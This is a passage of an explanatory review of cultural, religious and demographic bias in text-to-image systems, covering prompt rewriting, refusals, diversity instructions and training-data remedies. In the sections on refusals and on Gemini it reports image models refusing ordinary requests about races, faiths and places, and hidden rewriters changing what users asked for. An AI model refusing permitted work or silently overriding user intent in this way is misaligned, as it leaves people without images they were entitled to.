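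This causal test covers only one company's rewriter and four of the 31 pairings, all in English (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India). A smaller follow-up on Switzerland, in three languages, also found that rewriting added markers such as lederhosen and fondue. The researchers did not run the test for Finland, Egypt or Saudi Arabia, so the evidence for those places is a correlation. Across all 31 pairings, 33 to 46 percent of the words that were distinctive in the images were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts, depending on the system. The pairings include only one country south of the Sahara, Cameroon, and none in Southeast Asia.

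Some open models have a built-in language model that receives a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's words. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four such models with four that use simpler text encoders. The first four showed a stronger skew in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, though the two sets of models differ in other ways too. When the researchers removed the system prompt, prompts such as "a botanist" had weaker associations with gender, so the system prompt was part of the cause. An instruction to fill in details is enough to have this effect, even if it doesn't mention gender, because the language model then has to describe a particular botanist.

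### Requests that return no image

When an image generator refuses a request to show a group, the user gets no picture of that group, even if the underlying model can draw it well. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,831 prompts that drew on known stereotypes without stating the stereotyped attribute. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 percent of all prompts. It returned none for 44.0 percent of the prompts about race and 29.9 percent of those about religion. GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3 percent of all prompts.

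The prompts that failed all three times included "Brahmin people in a general social perception" and one for Persian people "described in terms of their social and cultural outlook". Dai and colleagues suggest that the refusal is triggered when a prompt both names a group and requests a description of it. That may be right, but a harmless prompt about a bartender also failed three times. The two prompts also read more like essay topics than descriptions of pictures. In its app, Nano Banana 2 sometimes responded to such prompts with text, so it may have processed some of them as questions.

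The percentages don't show how often Nano Banana 2 refuses ordinary requests, such as one for a Hindu wedding. The religion category had just 67 prompts, and the researchers had kept only prompts that tended to make another model, Qwen-Image, draw the stereotype. The difference between the two companies' models is more reliable, because both received the same prompts.

On another task, the difference went the other way. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked two models to edit 1,002 AI-generated faces so that the person looked Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, and also gay or straight. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused between 17 and 30 percent of the requests, depending on where the faces came from, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused almost none. The OpenAI model refused requests for Asian and Hispanic people more often than those for Black and White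 people, and requests for gay people more often than those for straight people. It sometimes refused a request, then accepted it on another try. Since every request combined an ethnic group with a sexual orientation, the study does not show how often the model would refuse requests that specified only an ethnic group.

Refusals can also keep a place out of generated images. In the prompt revision study, DALL-E 3 refused 72 percent of politics prompts about China, 66 percent of those about Taiwan and about half of those about Ukraine and Russia. It refused less than 17 percent of those about English-speaking countries. By 2026 this pattern had largely disappeared. Imagen 4 produced an image for every prompt, and GPT Image 1.5's refusals were not strongly skewed between places. In Alsudais's comparison of nationalities, OpenAI's software had blocked even everyday scenes from Sudan, South Sudan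 and Myanmar.

Companies add such filters mainly to prevent insulting or dangerous images. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025), who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, writes that an earlier model refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian", and that these refusals implied there was something offensive about looking Asian. A filter triggered by a group's name blocks ordinary pictures of that group along with hostile ones. If the user leaves out the name and tries again, the model will probably draw its default group instead.

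A check on finished images can have a similar effect without the user noticing. Suppose 10 percent of the images generated for an open prompt show members of a certain faith, and the check blocks 30 percent of those images but no others. The faith's share of the images users see then falls to 7.2 percent.

Jang describes OpenAI's policy since March 2025 as a move from blanket refusals towards narrower rules against real-world harm. Religion remains a sensitive subject, and OpenAI's test categories for ChatGPT Images 2.5 include religious figures and religious satire. A single rule for religious figures would affect faiths differently, since many Muslims object to any picture of Muhammad, while pictures of gods are central to much Hindu worship. OpenAI's published tests use only prompts designed to break its rules and give no figures for separate faiths, so they don't show how often the system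 blocks an ordinary devotional picture.

### Instructions to show more kinds of people

Companies have also used hidden steps to make missing groups appear. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, from July 2022, announced a technique to make images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. The company applied it whenever a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, as in "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent. It also did not explain how the technique worked.

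OpenAI was more open about the method with DALL-E 3 in 2023. Images from an early trial showed mostly white, young and female people, so the company tuned ChatGPT's instructions to add more diverse descriptions when it rewrote prompts. OpenAI internally scored how well the rewrites followed its guidelines, and the tuned instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewrite by a specially trained language model raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI launched without this step because the simpler version was faster.

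In a test for Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*, the prompt "a group of rich people" was rewritten to specify a diverse group. But slightly fewer than half of the 20 images showed some diversity of skin tone, and few of the people seemed to have Asian ancestry.

Google had a more public failure with its Gemini app, where it launched image generation in early February 2024 and suspended images of people about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range made no sense, and some historical images were inaccurate. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning consisted of hidden instructions,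 further training or both.

Raghavan argued for such steps on the grounds that people all over the world use the product, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want all of them to be of one ethnicity. Developers can also change an instruction quickly, without needing a new model. And an instruction can make the model show groups that it can draw but seldom does when the prompt doesn't specify a group.

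Prompt rewriting can name peoples that a user might not think of. The ten most distinctive words that DALL-E 3's rewriter added for China included Han, Uighur, Hui, Zhuang, Manchu and Tibetan, and those for Cameroon included Fulani and Bantu. The study does not explain this, but OpenAI's instruction to specify more diverse people is a likely reason. The lists for the two 2026 systems included no ethnic group for either country. Adding "Zhuang" to a prompt does not mean that DALL-E 3 could draw a recognisable Zhuang person.

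OpenAI wrote in the DALL-E 3 card that rewriting a prompt can change what the user meant, introduce new biases and go against the user's wishes. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. The resulting mix of people may also not match the population of any real place. Given the prompt "a family", DALL-E 3's rewriter described an East Asian mother and a white father with a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. Very few families anywhere look like this one, so a user in Dhaka or Lagos would still not see a family like those nearby.

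Users who can't see the rewritten prompt have a harder time correcting it, and they may blame the image model for the result or assume that the company has a political aim. Developers usually show rewritten prompts only through programming interfaces, if at all, and xAI stopped returning them around March 2026.

The instructions that OpenAI described cover race and gender but not religion. The 2022 change applied to prompts that describe a person, so it would not have reduced the share of churches in images generated from a prompt like "a place of worship".

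### More careful instructions

Newer methods try to vary only what the user left open. In FairPro, a method by Park and colleagues, the language model inside an image system checks each prompt for likely stereotypes and writes a new instruction for that prompt alone. For "a female data engineer", the person has to remain a woman, but her age and ethnicity can vary. FairPro reduced the skew in the models tested, and Qwen-Image's score on a standard test of following prompts fell only from 0.877 to 0.874. The method might prevent mistakes like Gemini's if the language model can recognize that a historical setting also limits who belongs in the picture, but the published results concern occupations. They also measure skew against an equal share for every category, not against the make-up of a country or the world.

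Dai and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they asked a language model to make prompts less stereotypical without telling it which stereotype to avoid. A combined score for bias and fidelity to the prompt fell by 0.8 points, whereas it rose by 8.6 when they named the stereotype. For "a mover helping with relocation", the model added work clothes when the stereotype wasn't named and "regardless of gender" when it was. A language model that has never learned how people stereotype a small faith probably couldn't identify what to correct.

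It is hard to tell how far companies still use diversity instructions. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI's March 2025 documentation for GPT-4o's image generator had a section on "Ahistorical and Unrealistic Bias", which he thought Gemini's failure had inspired. The system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, from April and September 2026, have no section on demographic bias and don't mention diversity instructions. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for version 2.0 describes a thinking mode that can search the web and develop a basic prompt into a researched image, which gives the language model more influence over the picture than before.

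For prompts about the United States, "ethnicity" was among the ten most distinctive words that GPT Image 1.5's rewriter added, and "Hispanic" was among Imagen 4's. So rewriters apparently still specified ethnicity in some American scenes in spring 2026. If rewriters also added such words in the January 2026 audit of open prompts, they had little effect, since nearly all the people were still labelled White. The models in that audit may have run without the same rewriters.

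### What is left for the training data to explain

Image models have strong defaults even when nobody rewrites the prompt. In the causal test, when the original prompts went straight to the image models, the images for the United States were already the closest to the default and those for India the furthest from it. Rewriting narrowed this gap somewhat because it moved the American images more than the Indian ones. The American default therefore exists in the image models and their text encoders as well as in the rewriters.

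Learned associations also limit how much added words can change an image. Dai and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3, an open model, on scenes where all three of its images showed the stereotype when the prompt left the choice open. The model followed 96.4 percent of requests that agreed with the stereotype. When requests contradicted it, the model followed only 37.8 percent, and nearly half of the images still showed the stereotype. Most of these stereotypes concern professions, race and gender, so the figures may differ for faiths. But a hidden instruction to show a Sikh wedding would also have to override learned associations, and it would fail completely if the model had never learned what a Sikh wedding looks like.

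The rewriter's tendencies also come from training data, mainly text. A language model probably adds pyramids to Egyptian scenes because so much writing about Egypt mentions them. The share of Egyptian pictures in LAION cannot explain why a rewriter put a pyramid behind a jogger, because counts of captioned pictures do not measure the influence of text. Refusals and diversity instructions depend even less on the image data, since a company can change them without retraining the image model.

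The training images therefore explain most when someone gives an open-ended prompt directly to an open model, and less when a user names a country or a faith in a commercial product. To find the cause in a particular case, an auditor needs the original prompt, the rewritten prompt and a record of refusals, but few companies provide all three. Without them, a developer might add thousands of pictures of Cairo offices to the training data and see little change, because the rewriter would still add pyramids to the prompts.

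## Does adding or reweighting training data bring absent groups back?

New training pictures can change how often the image model shows a group and how well it depicts that group, but they will not change what a prompt rewriter adds. Developers can use such pictures in several quite different ways.

### What each remedy changes

Crawling more of the web gives the model more distinct pictures of an underrepresented group but leaves the group's share about the same. If one picture in ten million shows a certain faith's temples, a dataset of 1 billion pictures has about 100 such pictures, and a dataset of 100 billion has about 10,000. The smaller count is below every imitation threshold that Verma and colleagues estimated.

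Reweighting raises the group's share without adding a single picture. To raise a share from $s$ to $q$, the training software has to show each of the group's pictures

$$w = \frac{q\,(1 - s)}{s\,(1 - q)}$$

times for every showing of another picture. African countries have 3.8 percent of the located English captions and 19 percent of the world's people, so $w$ is about 5.9. To get the same share with new photographs, a developer with 1 billion located pairs would need about 188 million more from Africa. New photographs add variety as well, but they cost money and need the consent of the people in them.

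Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of pictures, often a few hundred. Each picture has a large influence because the model trains on few others during this stage.

Better captions let a model learn more from pictures already in its training data. A model might learn about Onam from a photograph captioned "women arranging flowers for Onam", but not if the caption is "IMG_2041". Developers can also train on AI-generated pictures of the underrepresented group.

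### From 10 billion pairs to 100 billion

The largest datasets researchers had described by 2024 held around 10 billion image-text pairs. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 100 billion pairs at Google DeepMind. They removed harmful images and personal information but applied no quality or language filter. For comparison, they drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from the full dataset.

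They then trained SigLIP models in three sizes, each on 100 billion pairs in total, counting repeats. Each pair in the smallest dataset was used about 100 times and each pair in the largest was used once, so the amount of computing was the same for every dataset size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest model.

| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
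| ImageNet (object categories) | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| COCO (finding the caption for a picture) | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Dollar Street (naming household objects) | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Dollar Street (naming the country) | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| GeoDE (naming the country) | 43.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Finding the Telugu caption for a picture | 3.6 | 26.9 | 34.7 |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on the standard, mostly Western tests, but it did on the cultural ones. After seeing ten examples per country, the middle-sized model correctly named the country of a Dollar Street picture 41.7 percent of the time, up from 35.9 percent. Its score for naming the objects in those pictures fell by about a point. The gains were largest in telling countries apart, which an image generator also needs to learn to make Nigerian kitchens look different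 from American ones.

Telugu, a language of southern India, shows why distinct examples matter. It accounts for about 0.036 percent of the web pages in all three datasets, so every model was trained on roughly 36 million Telugu pairs, counting repeats. The model trained on the smallest dataset had only about 360,000 distinct Telugu pairs, each repeated 100 times, and learned almost nothing from them.

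A larger crawl did not reduce the model's gender bias. When the largest model had to label a random ImageNet picture "male" or "female", it chose "male" 85.0 percent of the time after training on 10 billion pairs and 86.6 percent after training on 100 billion. Its associations between gender and occupation did not weaken either. This is expected because a larger sample of the same web has the same skew. For the same reason, a larger crawl probably wouldn't make a generator show a faith that is rare in the data more often when the prompt doesn't specify one.

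Quality filters can undo much of the cultural benefit. Wang and colleagues compared a random selection of 5 billion English image-text pairs with 5 billion that had passed a CLIP filter. Filtering raised the average score on Western tests from 76.8 to 77.9 percent but lowered the average on cultural tests from 50.5 to 45.0. A second filter, which the researchers had trained on multilingual web data, lowered the cultural average to 38.2. Multilingual training is evidently not enough to make a filter keep pictures from other places.

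All of these models recognise pictures. The researchers also put them into PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures and captions them, and found no consistent gain from more data. But PaliGemma generates text, so this result doesn't show what 100 billion pairs would do for an image generator.

### Showing scarce languages more often

Wang and colleagues also tested reweighting. Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together made up 0.8 percent of their data, and the researchers raised each language to 1 percent of the examples used in training. The table gives the middle-sized model's average scores before and after this change. The first two columns show how well it matches pictures and captions, and the last shows its results on the Dollar Street, GeoDE and landmark tests.

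| Dataset | The seven languages | Other languages | Cultural picture tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion pairs | 12.3 → 21.2 | 44.5 → 43.8 | 52.3 → 52.0 |
| 10 billion pairs | 22.9 → 28.0 | 53.3 → 52.5 | 53.3 → 52.9 |
| 100 billion pairs | 25.0 → 29.9 | 54.6 → 54.3 | 56.0 → 56.7 |

Reweighting the smallest dataset helped the seven languages almost as much as collecting ten times the data would have, and the other languages lost less than a point. For a developer who can't crawl more of the web, reweighting is an easy improvement.

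Individual languages differed widely from the average. With the largest dataset, the model's score for picking the right caption rose from 20.5 to 34.2 percent in Swahili and didn't change in Hindi. Maori started with about 0.001 percent of the pages, or around a million pairs, so each pair had to appear about a thousand times. The model's success at finding the right picture for a Maori caption rose from 0.4 to 3.8 percent, which is still close to useless, because there were too few distinct examples for repetition to help much.

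The effect on pictures was also much weaker than on languages. The cultural average rose by 0.7 points with the largest dataset and fell slightly with the other two, although Wang and colleagues describe a significant improvement in cultural diversity. Language is an imperfect stand-in for place, since many pictures of India have English captions and gained nothing from the change.

Training on worldwide data from the start produced a similarly uneven result. Chuang and colleagues estimate that roughly 2 billion of the about 5 billion image-text pairs in the MetaCLIP 2 dataset are in English. They trained the same large model on English pairs alone and on pairs from all languages, showing it 13 billion pairs each time, including repeats. With all languages, accuracy on landmarks rose from 52.8 to 65.8 percent, while accuracy on Dollar Street stayed at 37.2 percent and accuracy on GeoDE rose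 from 93.4 to 94.3 percent. They also trained on all languages with 2.3 times as many showings, so that the model saw as much English as in the English-only run. Landmark accuracy then reached 69.0 percent, and the other two scores again barely changed. Landmarks also gained the most in the experiments by Pouget and colleagues.

The same project tested one of its balancing steps separately. Giving each language its own limit on common concepts, instead of using one limit for all languages, raised a small model's ImageNet score from 61.1 to 64.7 percent. Its score on the equivalent test in 280 languages stayed at 31.5 percent. Protecting rare concepts within each language did little for the non-English scores here, although it may have helped with things too rare for the test to include. Chuang and colleagues suggest their data could also be used for image generation, but they tested only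 recognition.

### Fine-tuning a generator on 200 pictures

For *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) worked with an image generator, Stable Diffusion. They recruited at least five people for each of China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria, all of whom had lived in the country for at least five years. Each person contributed 20 to 30 pictures, which they had taken themselves or found through Google, and wrote the captions. This gave 150 to 200 pictures per country, both traditional and modern, in nine categories, including religion and festivals.

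Training on so few pictures can make a model overfit, meaning it reproduces those pictures, or forget how to draw things it could draw before. The researchers limited both risks with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains small sets of numbers added to it. They also had another AI model write plain captions for the pictures. They then penalised the network when its predictions for the detailed captions moved away from its predictions for the plain ones, to keep a long caption from producing one memorised photograph.

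Their main idea was to use Stable Diffusion's own mistakes. For each real picture, the original model made an image of the same scene with the same layout, which typically got the cultural details wrong. The training then minimised

$$\max\big(d(\hat{x}, x^{+}) - \lambda\, d(\hat{x}, x^{-}) + m,\; 0\big)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the new model's image, $x^{+}$ the real picture, $x^{-}$ the original model's image and $d$ a measure of how different two pictures look. The weight $\lambda$ and the margin $m$ are fixed in advance. The result is smallest when the new image looks like the photograph and unlike the old mistake. Because the layout is the same in both, what remains to be learned is mostly things like roofs and clothing.

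Fifty-one people, each with at least five years' experience of one of the five countries, ranked four images per prompt from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). They made 766 comparisons in total, and the table shows the average ranks.

| Model | Represents the culture | Least offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Fine-tuned, with the penalty on memorising | 2.56 | 2.59 |
| The same, also comparing how images look | 2.35 | 2.30 |
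| The same, also using the old mistakes | 1.84 | 1.78 |

The fully fine-tuned model came first in the combined ranking for every country except India, where the version that did not use the old mistakes came first. All three fine-tuned versions used the same pictures, so much of the improvement came from training methods rather than the pictures. The rankings show that participants preferred the new images to the old ones, but not that they would accept the new images as accurate.

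A developer who relied on CLIP would have rejected the model participants liked best. CLIP's average score for how well images matched their prompts was lowest for that model, at 0.799, and highest for the original model, at 0.813.

The penalty on memorising reduced the similarity between generated images and the training pictures with the same captions from 0.591 under ordinary fine-tuning to 0.550, on a scale where 1 means identical. It also made the images for each prompt more varied, but some overfitting remained. The final model also showed a slight sign of forgetting, because its images were a little further from ordinary photographs in the COCO collection than the original model's.

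### When the model already knows

Fine-tuning may sometimes work by bringing out what a model has already learned. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) examines whether generated images fit the culture associated with the prompt's language. It concludes that the models tested have cultural representations, but that these are too weakly active unless the prompt gives an explicit cue.

The researchers identified neurons (single units within the network) linked to culture and adjusted them. They then compared images made before and after the adjustment from the same prompt and starting noise. The adjusted images scored higher on an automated test that used questions about the culture shown and covered 15 regions, and human raters also found them more faithful. Variety and overall image quality hardly changed. The method worked with some fine-tuning and with no training at all, including on prompts from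 outside the researchers' test set.

If a model can draw a culture once someone adjusts a few neurons, a shortage of pictures is not the main reason the culture was missing. Some subjects do need new pictures, because no adjustment will make a model draw a local deity it has never seen. Before collecting pictures, a developer could check whether a detailed prompt already produces the right image.

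### National models

Some countries have enough pictures to train or adapt a model of their own. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues mention Japanese Stable Diffusion and China's ERNIE-ViLG 2.0, which depicted Japan and China better after training on millions of culturally relevant image-text pairs. They add that nobody can check millions of pictures for stereotypes. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) also describes such large national datasets as generally successful but notes that underrepresented cultures lack the material for them.

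Researchers in South Korea have been especially active. *KoDi* (Jung, Lee and Choi, 2025) presents a Korean diffusion model that takes prompts in two languages. *K-StyleLoRA* (Lee, 2025) adapts a model to traditional Korean images and uses CLIP to assess which features are culturally relevant. Relying on CLIP for this is risky, given how it rated the images in the five-country experiment.

The country's heritage agency has gone further with captions. According to The Asia Business Daily's *National Heritage Promotion Agency Unveils Results of "Traditional Folk Painting Data" Project*, its new dataset has 9,119 images of folk paintings and their details, with 77,388 caption entries in Korean and English, or more than eight per image. The team checked artists' periods and motifs against museum collections. The agency demonstrated a model trained on the dataset, but that can't show how often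 the model gets a motif wrong.

Computing power is a limit even in a rich country. KAIST MLP Lab, a group at a leading Korean university, trained the image model *KORMo-VL-Diffusion* (2026) from scratch with a high proportion of pictures of Korean daily life, but released it unfinished because the lab ran short of graphics processors.

*CRAFT* (2025) does similar work for Russia, adapting image generation with a dataset of Russian culture. Japan, China, South Korea and Russia all have their own technology companies and many web pages in their own languages. Haiti and Zimbabwe, which Basu and colleagues often found underrepresented, have far fewer of both. A national model also helps only the people who choose to use it, and a Korean model can depict Nigeria as poorly as an American one does.

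### Training on generated pictures

Filling these shortages with generated pictures would make things worse for a group that the model cannot draw. The model that responded to "Onam" with a scene of mourning would produce thousands of mourning scenes captioned "Onam", and the next model trained on them would learn the mistake more thoroughly.

Generated training images make more sense for a group that a model draws well on request but leaves out by default. A developer could generate images with the prompt "Sikh wedding", caption some of them simply "wedding", and train a new model on them. That model should then be more likely to show a Sikh wedding when the prompt doesn't ask for one. But generated images tend to be less varied than real ones, so the added weddings could all look much alike.

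Repeated training on generated pictures can also remove rare things by chance. If a developer generates a training set in which something should appear $n$ times on average, the probability that it never appears is about $e^{-n}$, which is 37 percent for $n = 1$ and 5 percent for $n = 3$. A model trained only on a set that lacks it has no way to recover it.

Tuning to people's preferences makes the loss systematic. In the earlier example, it cut a group's share from 10 to 3.9 percent. If the next model learned from those images and the developer tuned it the same way, the share would fall to 1.5 percent. A third round would reduce it to about 0.6 percent.

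Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each new model on the previous model's output and found that rare cases disappeared first. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added the generated data to it, and found that errors stopped growing from one generation to the next. Developers who keep their real pictures can therefore avoid model collapse, but this does little to protect a group with hardly any real pictures.

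Generated pictures are safer as examples of what to avoid. In the five-country experiment, the new model improved because training pushed it away from Stable Diffusion's images of Nigeria or Korea.

### Methods that need no retraining

A user can also show the model what something looks like. IP-Adapter is an add-on that lets image generators accept a picture as part of the prompt, and ImageRAG finds suitable pictures automatically. *SAVIER* (2026), a method for Vietnamese culture, cites both and uses outside evidence to inspect and repair generated images. A few good photographs of a mridangam drum could be enough for the model to draw one, even if the training data had almost none. But the reference pictures have to include the drum, and someone has to recognise that the prompt calls for it.

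Describing an object in the prompt can also partly make up for missing training data. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) looks up information about a cultural object and refines the prompt in several rounds. Its example is the *hangari*, a Korean storage jar. A model that has never learned the word may still be able to draw a large brown earthenware jar with a lid. Descriptions help less with faces, or with temples whose carvings would take pages to describe.

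Other methods aim to increase variety while the model generates images. *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Vendi score, a measure of variety. During denoising, the method steers each new image away from those already made, while a small set of real photographs keeps the variation realistic. In tests based on GeoDE and Dollar Street, it made images more varied, including for the regions with the worst earlier results, without lowering their quality. It addresses flattening directly and needs far fewer photographs than retraining, but it can only vary what the model is able to draw.

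### Bringing a group back when nobody names it

Most of the successes with generators come from prompts that name a culture. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues distinguish the goal of accurate images for a named culture from that of varied images for an open prompt, and say their method focuses on accuracy. They show promising images for the open prompt "a photo of a person", but they did not count who appears in them or ask participants to rate them.

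Whether added pictures change the output for open prompts depends heavily on their captions. In the earlier example, the training data had 900 pictures of church weddings and 100 of Sikh weddings, and the caption said only "wedding" for 90 percent of the church pictures and 20 percent of the Sikh ones. A developer could make the two groups equal in number by adding 800 pictures of Sikh weddings. The table shows the resulting share of Sikh weddings among images for the prompt "wedding", using the same idealised formula for guidance as before.

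| Captions of the 800 new pictures | Guidance w = 1 | Guidance w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No new pictures | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| All say "Sikh wedding" | 2.4% | below 0.01% |
| 20 percent say only "wedding" | 18% | 1.1% |
| 90 percent say only "wedding" | 48% | 43% |

If every new caption names the faith, the added pictures don make Sikh weddings any more common in images generated from the prompt "wedding". Strong guidance makes them rarer, because a smaller fraction of the Sikh pictures is now captioned with just "wedding", and guidance amplifies the effect of that drop. The effect would be less strict in real models, because their text encoders represent "wedding" and "Sikh wedding" as related, so some of what a model learns from one carries over to the other.

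Careful collectors may run into this problem more often than careless ones. Someone who photographs a Sikh wedding for a cultural dataset will naturally caption it as Sikh, and the model needs that caption to draw a Sikh wedding on request. To serve both specific and general prompts, developers can train on each picture with two captions, one that names the faith and one that says only "wedding". They would have to caption church weddings the same way, or the prompt "wedding" would still mostly produce church weddings.

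## Why is a representative image collection hard to build?

Anyone who collects pictures to fill the gaps in web data first has to decide how often each group should appear. The table gives three possible mixes, in percent of images, for the prompt "a place of worship" typed by a user in India. The world figures leave out people with no religion.

| Faith of the building | Equal shares | World's believers (Pew Research Center, 2020) | India's population (2011 census) |
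|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 20 | 38 | 2 |
| Muslim | 20 | 34 | 14 |
| Hindu | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Buddhist | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 3 |

Giving each religion an equal share of the images makes small faiths visible, but the size of that share depends on which religions the compiler lists separately. If Sikhs, Jews and Jains are each listed separately, the share of churches falls from 20 to 12.5 percent. Matching each religion's share of the world's believers gives every believer the same weight, but a synagogue would then appear about once in 400 images.

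India's own religious shares come closest to what the user sees in the street, but images based on a country's shares mostly show the majority's religion. A Hindu in Bangladesh, where Hindus are a small minority, would see fewer temples under Bangladeshi shares than under the world's. The product would also need the user's location, and even that wouldn't be enough for a teacher in Delhi who might want pictures for a lesson on world religions.

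Porikli and Porikli found that 83 percent of the images Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for neutral religious prompts were Christian, a much higher share than in any of the three mixes. That share would be representative of a country where about five in six believers are Christian.

### Should a model mirror its data?

One view is that a model should reproduce the proportions in its training data. People learn what "wedding" means from how others use the word, and a model that follows the captions does the same. Anyone with access to the data can check whether the model matches it. A developer who changes the proportions must choose new ones for users who never agreed to them, and may apply them where they make no sense, as Google did with historical scenes in 2024.

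The opposing view is that a developer who leaves the data alone adopts the choices of the many people who shaped it. In the audit by Hong and colleagues, the CLIP filter raised the share of English captions from about a third to more than half. A model could mirror the data from before or after filtering, but neither version shows how people live, because so many of the pictures come from online shops and stock-photo agencies.

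Images can also change people's beliefs about how common a group is, according to user studies cited in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026). Those studies dealt with gender in online images, so they support the same claim about religious groups only by analogy.

For open prompts, the case for correcting the proportions in the data seems stronger than the case for mirroring them. The share of churches in a web crawl depends on who published pictures and which filter the developer used, and neither is a reason to show users that share. The case for mirroring is stronger when the prompt or setting already limits who belongs in the picture. It is also a good reason to publish the proportions, whatever the developer does about them.

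### From a measurement to a rule

Smith and colleagues surveyed research from 2022 to 2025 and found that many papers confuse measuring a skew with judging it. They define "bias" as a measured difference between groups. A study uses what they call target fairness if it names an ideal and measures how far a model is from it. Threshold fairness also requires a rule for how far the model can be from the ideal and still pass.

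For the place of worship, the measured Christian share was 83 percent, and the target could be 38 percent. A rule might require the share to be within 5 points of that target, with 95 percent confidence. Measuring a share of that size to within 5 points takes about 360 images. The same rule would not detect the absence of the faiths in the table's last row, because a model that never showed them would be only 3 points off. A rule based on ratios, like the two-thirds cutoff Basu and colleagues used for countries, would detect it.

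The distinction between a target and a threshold is hard to apply. In 2023, Naik and Nushi compared generated images of 43 occupations with American workforce statistics and found that only 8 occupations were within 5 percent of those statistics. Smith and colleagues list this study in one place as having only a target and in another as having a threshold.

Their more serious complaint is that researchers rarely defend their targets. Papers that aim for equal shares or census figures mostly assume this is fair. A model can also meet the target and still serve a group badly, for instance by drawing its members less well. Smith and colleagues call equal quality across groups "performance parity". For a faith with few followers, this may matter more than how often it appears in generated images, since most people who want a picture of a Jain temple will ask for one by name.

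### Faith that a camera cannot see

Whatever mix of groups the builders of a collection want, someone has to decide which group each picture belongs to. Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) note in *Flickr Africa*, a study of photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr, that religion and ethnicity are difficult or impossible to determine by looking at a picture.

Suppose one in ten members of a faith wears a visible sign of it. A collector who identifies members by sight will gather pictures of only those who wear the sign, and a model trained on the collection will learn that everyone in the faith wears it. An auditor who counts by sight will miss nine in ten members, even in a representative set, and may conclude that the faith is underrepresented. The quickest way to raise the auditor's count is to add pictures of members who wear the sign, which makes the stereotype worse.

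Religious buildings are easier to label by faith, because a congregation usually displays its name outside. But *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an image collection of everyday objects from six world regions, merged stupas, temples, churches, mosques and chapels into one class, "religious building". A single class made sense for comparing regions, but the labels don't identify which faiths the collection covers.

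Dataset builders can ask people about their ancestry instead of guessing it from pictures. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a Sony AI dataset in which people reported their own ancestry by choosing from 20 subregions of the world. Xiang and colleagues preferred ancestry to race because racial categories differ from country to country. They also argue that guessing such traits from pictures can entrench stereotypes and hurt the people it misclassifies.

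Collectors who ask people about their identity still have to decide how finely to divide the categories. Naggita and colleagues call for research on tribal diversity in African images because researchers more often study race and ethnicity. But for a collection of a given size, finer categories leave fewer pictures in each group. When Xiang and colleagues combined age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, they got 1,234 groups, and half of these had nine pictures or fewer.

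A collector can avoid some of this by labelling events and objects instead of people, so nobody has to record what each person believes.

### Pictures that a community does not want

Some pictures are scarce because the people concerned do not want them made or shown. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia restrict images of people who have died, and several Pueblo communities in New Mexico forbid photographs of their ceremonies. Both gaps would count as underrepresentation in a tally of images, but a collector who filled them to improve the tally would wrong the communities.

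Participants in *Going PLACES*, who came from India, Ghana and Nigeria, also objected to images of scenes that broke religious or cultural norms. They flagged people wearing sandals inside a temple, which violates its purity, and Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which is taboo in their part of Ghana. The prompts had asked for both scenes. *Going PLACES* leaves open how a model should handle such requests. Refusing them would respect the norms, but would also stop a Ga writer from illustrating a story about someone who fishes on a Tuesday.

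Indigenous peoples make the broader claim that they should control data about themselves. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply a similar idea to data. Under these principles, a people should benefit collectively from data about itself and have authority over how others use that data.

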